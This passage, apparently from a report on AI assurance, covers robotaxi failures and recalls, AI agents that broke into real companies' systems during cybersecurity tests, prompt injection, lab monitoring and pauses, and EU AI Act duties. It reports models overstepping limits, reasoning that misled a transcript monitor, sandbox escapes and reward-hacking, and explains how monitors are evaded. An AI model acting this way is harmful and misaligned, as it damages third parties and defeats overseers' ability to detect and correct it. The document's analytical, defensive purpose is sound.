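In the example, doubling the fleet triples the wait for an answer, while a test with one car would show an answer arriving in half a minute. A company that has managed a small power cut with a small fleet therefore has little evidence about how it would manage a large cut with a large fleet. Adding staff and reducing requests shorten the wait about equally. A company can hardly double its staff within an hour, but it can tell its cars that the power is out so that they send fewer requests. More cars then cross dark junctions without a human check.

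The real situation was worse than the example in at least two ways. First, stalled cars block other cars, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Second, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed in the power cut, and a car without a connection cannot request help.

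Directability is thus limited by how many people are available to direct the cars and by who is allowed to do so. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone, and finally take the controls if the company releases them. Each failed attempt takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

### School buses and a wrong answer

Remote help can also be wrong, even when it arrives promptly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report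 by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, records that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that nobody was hurt. The Waymo car had been the first to stop, and staying there would have kept it within the law.

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, traces the fault to a conflict between two rules. Cars had to stay still for a school bus with its signals on, but they also had to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which included school buses. After an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified the waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

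Both rules were sensible, and the second had caused no such trouble before the release. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated them by 17 November 2025 so that staying still for the bus took priority. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was an adequate remedy, and NHTSA (2026) stated that most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation had occurred after the remedy date. The causes are still under investigation, but one cause in the January case was a person's mistake, which a change in the software's priorities could not have prevented.

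### What regulators knew

Regulators can correct such faults only if they learn of them, and Cruise at first left out the most important fact, the dragging. The day after the collision, its staff met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. The staff tried to show the full video, but technical problems interrupted it. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports Quinn Emanuel's finding that they did not mention the dragging aloud either. By then more than 100 people at Cruise, including its chief executive, knew about it, according to Koopman. The company's first two written reports to the federal regulator also omitted it, and the video that journalists saw ended at impact.

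The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise soon stopped all its driverless services. The chief executive resigned and the company cut 24% of its staff. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and the legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

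Lack of information was also a problem after the power cut. At a hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative refused to say how many cars had stalled and called the figure a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the number three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. The city still could not tell where the cars had stopped or for how long, which it needs to know to plan ambulance routes.

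California tightened its rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that match the failures in San Francisco. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency area, order their cars out within two minutes. They must submit a safety case (an assurance case for safety) that covers operations as well as hardware and software. The DMV may also restrict a fleet's size, speed or location instead of suspending it. Companies may find the two-minute rule hard to meet in a traffic jam, since a car stuck behind a stalled car cannot leave.

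Authority over the cars remains divided between the California Public Utilities Commission and the DMV. When Waymo applied to serve more of California, San Diego's public transport operator objected that stalled cars could block its trams, and cited the power cut. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that officials asked Waymo about its procedures for major disruptions and then approved the expansion in August. They ruled that the objection was outside their remit because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. Groups representing blind people supported the application, a reminder that keeping the cars off the road also has drawbacks.

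### The recalls of 2026

Several of Waymo's later recalls also concerned cars that kept going when they should have stopped. In April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it, which led to a recall in May. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents during April and May in closed construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In some of these, the software had prioritized avoiding another hazard on the road, so one protective rule had overridden another, as with the school buses (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Federal agencies are also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

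In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV then barred the company from California's freeways (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). It called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways but let them continue on other streets, a much narrower measure than its suspension of Cruise. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was because the cars entered closed freeway lanes, five months after the recall over construction zones, and the other was because they failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

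### What an average safety record can establish

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same areas. They counted Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to the federal regulator and human drivers' crashes from police records, then adjusted the human figures for where Waymo drives and for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

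The difference is too large to dismiss, but the comparison has limits. Waymo's own employees chose the method. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the result doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, and Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. It therefore doesn't show how safe the cars are on the roads from which California has now barred them.

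Deaths are rarer still, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles for American drivers. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30). A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than human drivers'.

Even that calculation assumes the system stays the same and its failures are independent. A single software release introduced the school-bus fault, so the millions of miles driven before it could not have revealed the problem. Crash statistics also omit harm without a crash, such as the 40-minute delay to the ambulance.

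A larger fleet accumulates miles faster but doesn't go through more blackouts. If a blackout of this size hits a city once in five years, five years of driving will include about one, whether the company has 100 cars there or 10,000. The company's driving record can therefore be excellent evidence about ordinary trips but almost no evidence about a day when every car needs help, so the company has to rehearse for that day. San Francisco has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with the city, in exercises on paper and on the road.

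## AI agents that acted on real computer systems during tests

Developers of AI agents also simulate dangerous situations, and in 2026 some of these tests harmed companies that were not involved. An agent carries out a task in many steps, usually with nobody checking each one. To find out how much damage an agent could do in the wrong hands, developers ask it to break into computers set up for the test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had instead broken into other people's computers.

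The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model was given an invented story and had to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models also ran without the filters used in Anthropic's public products, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do on their own.

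| Model | What it did | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
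| Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, from which 15 outside systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that everything was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that a model had tried to hide its actions or pursued any goal besides the flag.

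### How Anthropic judged the models

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they found were part of the exercise, and Anthropic accepted what they wrote. By September, it thought that accepting this had been a mistake.

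The evidence came mostly from reruns, in which researchers went back to a point in the record of the Mythos 5 run, edited what the model had in front of it and let it continue. Clearer signs of a real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence of a real internet was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw single results from the run without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Early in the original run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrote that the date on the systems, 2026, proved they were staged.

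Anthropic calls the first fault biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whichever way lets it continue. It calls the second recklessness, meaning that the model will keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The reruns support both descriptions fairly well. They do not establish what Mythos 5 believed, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The behaviour matters more for assurance, and it was harmful whatever the model believed.

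In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. That decision also looks less reassuring now, because when researchers restarted the model from the same turn many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns.

None of these break-ins would have happened without the faulty connection. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which its internet access was intentional.

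### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, also in a test by Irregular. In one run it guessed passwords until one worked, and in two others it used publicly exposed login details. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and the incidents caused no damage. Google did not consider this misalignment. It confirmed the incidents only in September, after a newspaper had reported them. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) quotes Google's reason for not disclosing them earlier, which was that "the model acted appropriately".

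Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini had already broken in. Three stops are also weak evidence that it would usually stop. A model that stops only 37% of the time would stop three times in a row about 1 time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), and the research model at Anthropic had also stopped in its one run.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after the testing company Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. Meta promised a full retrospective "once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). All three developers used Irregular and were affected by its mistake, so their incidents are not three independent signs of how often test environments leak.

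In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes this escape from the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which resulted from configuration errors. Checking the settings would have prevented those incidents but not the escape at OpenAI.

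### What a test of the model could have found

The incidents at Anthropic had at least three causes, which belong to different factors.

| Cause | Factor | What could have revealed it | Could a test of the model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test machines had internet access | Security | A check of every network path before the run | No |
| The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real | Robustness and safety | A scenario with mixed signals and no permitted solution | Yes, with the right scenario |
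| Nobody noticed for months | Governability | Live monitoring and staff who act on its alerts | No |

The third cause is easy to underrate. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August. Before the summer it had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. If a company reads a random 1% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes any of seven bad runs is about 7% (1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 0.07). Anthropic's first full search covered about 141,000 runs but missed the January case because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. A second search covered 481 million transcripts. Filtering for simple signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any further incidents as serious as the four already known. The search did find those four again, which is some evidence that it works.

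Only the second cause lies in the model, and Anthropic did not detect it in its tests before release. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a scenario, in which another AI system simulates the environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and has run each model through it 150 times. In a second scenario, a model doing ordinary software work cannot finish its task without trying to escape its test environment.

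| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst of its production models in both scenarios, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often. The newer models did better than Mythos 5, but about a third of their runs in the first scenario still included an action such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person.

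These percentages are hard to apply to real use. The AI system that simulates the environment pushes the model towards bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. Also, in every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had correctly written that at least part of the scene was fake. The test can therefore show how a model acts when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, but the danger comes from models that conclude this wrongly. Measuring how often that happens would require a real target, so more simulated runs would not solve the problem.

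### A trade-off made on weak evidence

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained the other version without these tasks and also trained it to ask fewer unnecessary questions. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it because staff found it much more usable.

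Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training Mythos 5 from a midpoint with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also no longer thinks the tasks did much to make the model lazy, which had been the worry. It had treated safety and usability as conflicting before it had good evidence that they did. If its new view is right, it gave up some safety for usability that it could largely have had anyway.

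Other training tasks may have done harm, because a model can learn to cheat when a flaw in a task lets it collect the reward without doing the work. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on such tasks and tested it in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. This is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to such attacks, but Anthropic has not found a single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

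### Monitors that a model can talk round

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The action filter in this table is part of a coding product and checks each step before it happens, while the transcript monitor checks the record afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action filter | Would block 66% of actions | Would block 55% | Would block 7% |
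| Transcript monitor | Flags about 1% | Flags about 50% | Flags the run only because the model itself noted the harm |

The transcript monitor missed the worst incident because it read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of cases. But for the research model, the reasoning revealed the harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but this would cost more and produce more false alarms.

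The filters on Anthropic's public models block hacking exercises in general, so they would have stopped all three incidents almost immediately. They would also block a test of hacking ability. Developers have to remove a protection to measure the danger it guards against, so the test environment has to provide the missing protection.

Anthropic paused these tests while it changed how it runs them. A new monitor watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to leave the test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check the network before every evaluation and confirm that the challenge has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tries other routes. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".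 If somebody has left a connection open, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to misread everything it finds online, while the instruction still applies.

### Prompt injection

This kind of instruction only helps if the model can tell it apart from the other text it reads. A language model receives its task, the user's messages, web pages and files as one long stream of text. In a prompt injection, someone places text in that stream so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in material the agent will read, without talking to the agent. For example, if a hospital uses an agent to summarise incoming email, a stranger might send an email with a line asking the agent to forward the day's patient list.

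Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI to follow, affects products in ordinary use, though it played no part in the tests at Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes how researchers at the security company Tenable used it against a Gemini assistant that helps customers manage their cloud computing. Google has since fixed the weaknesses.

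Prompt injection creates a trade-off between directability and security. If an agent acts on any new instruction, its user can easily redirect it, but so can anyone else who can get text in front of it. If it ignores all text after its first instruction, it resists injection, but its user can't correct it. A filter that guesses which instructions are genuine doesn't remove this trade-off. For example, if an agent receives 1,000 genuine corrections and 10 planted ones, and its filter rejects 2% of the genuine ones and 90% of the planted ones, one attack succeeds and the agent ignores its user 20 times. A stricter filter would block more attacks but also more of the user's corrections.

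The conflict largely disappears if commands arrive by a route that outsiders cannot write to. The simplest such route is a stop button separate from the text the agent reads. The hospital could also set different requirements for different commands, since a false "stop" usually does less harm than a false "send". For example, it might let any member of staff halt the agent but only the responsible clinician change its task.

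*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to the whole task. In its system, CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which cannot take any action, reads the emails and web pages and extracts values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action. The stranger's email can still supply a wrong date, but it cannot add a step that forwards the patient list. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, and processed nearly three times as much text.

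The separation is less useful when the user's request is "do what this email asks", because the user has authorized the email's instructions. The system can ask for confirmation, but with many agents this leads to the same queues for human help that left Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights.

Most other defences train the model to ignore planted instructions or use a filter to recognise them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reported that attacks on an agent in a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without such defences and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, the company had reduced the rate to about 1% with a newer model. An attacker who can make many attempts may still succeed. If each planted page works 1% of the time, an agent that reads 50 of them has about a 39% chance of obeying at least one (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39).

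Measured attack success rates depend on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found rates close to zero. A buyer should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to look for a way around it.

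### Stopping work inside OpenAI

A company also needs to be able to stop its own work, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own rules required a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

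The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, stopped training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and the controls that followed. These models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for gaps in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

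The 35 seconds needed for a halt are counted from when somebody gives the order. If a monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alert and an engineer takes 20 minutes to decide, the halt makes up about 2% of the delay. In the incidents at Anthropic, months passed before anybody knew there was something to stop. A halt also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed the package it uploaded, which stayed online for most of an hour.

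Faster detection costs money because it takes more computing. The 20% figure in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* means that a job that used 100 units of computing now uses about 120. The article also reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, and the Mythos 5 case supports this warning.

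The outcome of a review depends on who has the authority to reject a proposal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who decide are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success. The pauses show that they sometimes accept delays, but both lasted about two weeks or less, so it is unclear whether they would accept a much longer one.

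### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders could verify very little of this on their own. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, and the public learned of Google's incidents from a newspaper. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised the developers had not monitored their agents in real time. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

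Companies have begun to give some outsiders access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks. Its researchers can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with them. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR has the same access to internal systems as an employee. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can check its interpretation of the worst incident.

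Such access can reveal faults that a company has missed or not mentioned. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to these runs for its most capable models.

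Because these arrangements are voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can decline to invite the investigators again. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. The European Commission has legal powers over model providers. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's and the EU's rules, applies to models inside the company only in some cases, and the model that set off the September pause was still in research.

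With a little cooperation, some claims would be easy to check. For example, an evaluator could start a harmless job at OpenAI without warning the staff, order a halt and time how long the halt takes. Confirming that a company has had no other incidents is much harder, because the evaluator needs every transcript, including any the company has forgotten about.

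## The EU AI Act and how a law ranks the factors

METR's investigations were voluntary, but in the European Union some AI assurance is a legal duty. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU ("providers"), wherever they are based, and to organisations in the EU that use such systems ("deployers"). A city that builds a model for its own welfare office is both a provider and a deployer.

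The Act sorts AI by the danger it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, mostly according to what people use it for, and the duties depend on the category. It does not rank the nine factors. The original text, which the AGORA database lists as *EU AI Act*, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

| Level | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Scoring citizens by their social behaviour and treating them worse for it | Nobody may supply or use the system |
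| High-risk uses | Deciding who receives benefits, filtering job applications | Risk management, data checks, records, information, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Duties of disclosure | A chatbot, an AI-generated photograph | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark the content |
| General-purpose models | The language model behind a chatbot | Documentation, and for the most capable models also risk tests, incident reports and cybersecurity |

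A system can fall under more than one level. For example, a chatbot that decides whether people qualify for a benefit is high-risk and must also tell them that it is a machine.

The Act's risk levels limit which trade-offs a provider may make. A city could not defend a banned social score by showing that it was accurate, secure and treated every group equally. The provider of a high-risk system must meet every requirement but may make trade-offs in how it meets them. Providers of most other systems, such as spam filters, have hardly any duties under the Act.

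### A benefits system under the Act

*Annex III* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

*Essential Services*, a page of guidance from the European Commission, classifies a tool that flags benefit applications for fraud investigation as high-risk, even if a person investigates and decides. The flag can delay or suspend a benefit, so it influences the outcome. By this reasoning, a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check is high-risk. The Act's entry on credit scores exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's fraud detector is treated more leniently.

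Small differences in what a tool does can change whether it is high-risk. A chatbot that gives a caseworker an applicant's age is exempt if the caseworker must review the information, while one that answers legal questions about the same application is high-risk. The high-risk category also includes a system that checks whether people are eligible before inviting them to a health screening, but not one that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable public services. Hans de Zwart's suggested alternative for Amsterdam, an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it, could therefore be classified either way.

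The European Commission publishes the current law article by article, including Article 9 on risk management, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 27 on fundamental rights. The Act names only some of the nine factors, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Article | Duty for a benefits system | Closest factors |
|---|---|---|
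| 9 | Identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Safety, equity, privacy |
| 10 | Use suitable data and look for biases that could lead to discrimination | Equity, reliability |
| 11 | Document how the system meets the requirements | Governability |
| 12 | Record events automatically while the system runs | Governability |
| 13 | Give the welfare office instructions that explain the output and its limits | Interpretability |
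| 14 | Enable staff to monitor, override and stop the system | Directability, interpretability |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliability, robustness, security |
| 27 | Assess, before first use, whom the system could harm and how | Equity, privacy, governability |

Privacy has no separate article here because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers personal data. The Act also separates robustness from security differently than MITRE's list does. It puts errors and faults under robustness and inputs designed to mislead a model under cybersecurity.

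The Act's oversight rules address over-reliance, a problem that appeared in the experiments with clinicians. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. Making people aware of this risk is easier than enabling them to recognise a wrong prediction, and the article sets no test of how often they catch one. When a system identifies a person by face or another bodily trait, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not cover benefits decisions, and the law allows exceptions to it for police and border control.

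Article 27 applies to the deployer, in this case the city. The city must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and the specific harms they face. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then sends the result to the national supervisory authority. The assessment doesn't have to include consulting the people affected, so a city could complete it without asking a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the article sets only a minimum and that national authorities may examine systems more rigorously before use. It contrasts this with providers' duties, which are the same across the EU so that products can move freely.

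### "Acceptable" risk without a number

Article 9 requires that the risks remaining after the provider has reduced them be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It does not define "acceptable" or set a limit. Under the same article, providers must also consider how the Act's requirements interact and find "an appropriate balance", which is the closest the Act comes to a general rule on trade-offs.

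The Act requires numbers only for testing, because the provider must choose its measures and thresholds before it tests the system. Suppose two providers each offer a fraud detector. The first accepts wrongly flagging up to 5% of honest applicants, and its system flags 4%. The second accepts up to 1%, and its system flags 2%. The first system passes its provider's test and the second fails, although in a city with 20,000 honest applicants the first would wrongly flag 800 and the second 400.

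For benefits systems, the provider normally also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. A supervisory authority can challenge the result later, but the law contains no number to compare it with.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written while the law was a draft, called the Commission's approach unworkable. The draft required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. The article favoured a reasonableness test that would weigh costs against benefits, guidance from regulators, and more involvement of the people concerned. The final text is milder. It refers to the "relevant" residual risk and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

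The same error rate matters more in some uses than in others, which is a reason to set different thresholds for different uses rather than a single threshold or none. Without thresholds, the Act ensures that somebody makes and records a judgement about risk, but does not specify how strict that judgement must be.

### When finding discrimination requires sensitive data

The Act is much more specific about one conflict between equity and privacy. To find out whether a benefits system wrongly flags one ethnic group more often, a city needs to know the ethnic origin of at least some applicants. The GDPR prohibits using data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not among these special categories, which is one reason Amsterdam could study them more easily than ethnicity.

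A city could try to guess ethnic origin from surnames, but wrong guesses make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. Suppose the system wrongly flags 20% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size, and the guess is wrong for one person in five in each group. The measured rates would then be 18% (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10) for people assigned to the first group and 12% for those assigned to the second, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

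Article 10(5) of the original Act therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary" and under six conditions:

| Condition | Consequence for a welfare office |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | It must consider less intrusive tests first |
| Technical limits on re-use, and strong security such as pseudonyms | It replaces names with codes and keeps the data away from fraud investigators |
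| Strict and documented control of access | Only authorised staff see the data |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | It cannot simply hand the records to an outside auditor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends | It may have to collect the data again for a later check |
| A written explanation of why the data were strictly necessary | A data protection authority can examine the decision |

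Some of these conditions put privacy ahead of other factors. Smart Check's bias changed direction between testing and live use. A city that deleted its data after a repair that seemed to work would find it harder to notice such a reversal. The ban on access by other parties limits independent scrutiny, although Amsterdam's arrangement, in which officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, would avoid this problem.

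In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the summary on IPEX, an exchange platform for EU parliaments, it would let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data to counter bias, subject to safeguards. The argument for this was that bias can also occur outside high-risk systems and have causes other than what providers do. The main objection was that a narrow exception would become a general one, and many more organisations would hold data on people's health or origin that could be stolen or misused by staff. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim but wanted to keep the test of strict necessity and limit the use of the data to cases where the risk was serious enough.

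The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took a middle course. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which covers all AI systems and models. Organisations that the old rule left out may use sensitive data only if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The strict necessity requirement and all six conditions also apply to them, but this rule does not require them to look for bias.

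The move also changed when organisations can use the permission. Article 10 belongs to the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet, while Article 4a has applied since the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Providers can therefore look for bias before the high-risk rules require it. But a city that has never recorded ethnic origin still has to ask applicants for it, and those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

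### Later deadlines and missing standards

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for uses such as benefits and by a year for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most disclosure duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
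| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for systems that public authorities already use |

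If a city welfare office introduces a fraud model in November 2027 and does not change its design significantly, it has until August 2030 to comply. A bank that introduces a credit score in the same month may never have to comply unless it changes the design significantly. Organisations therefore have an incentive to launch a system shortly before the deadline and then leave it alone, which is a problem if the system needs improvement.

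The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then officially recognises them. A company that follows one may presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. The EU also blamed the late creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

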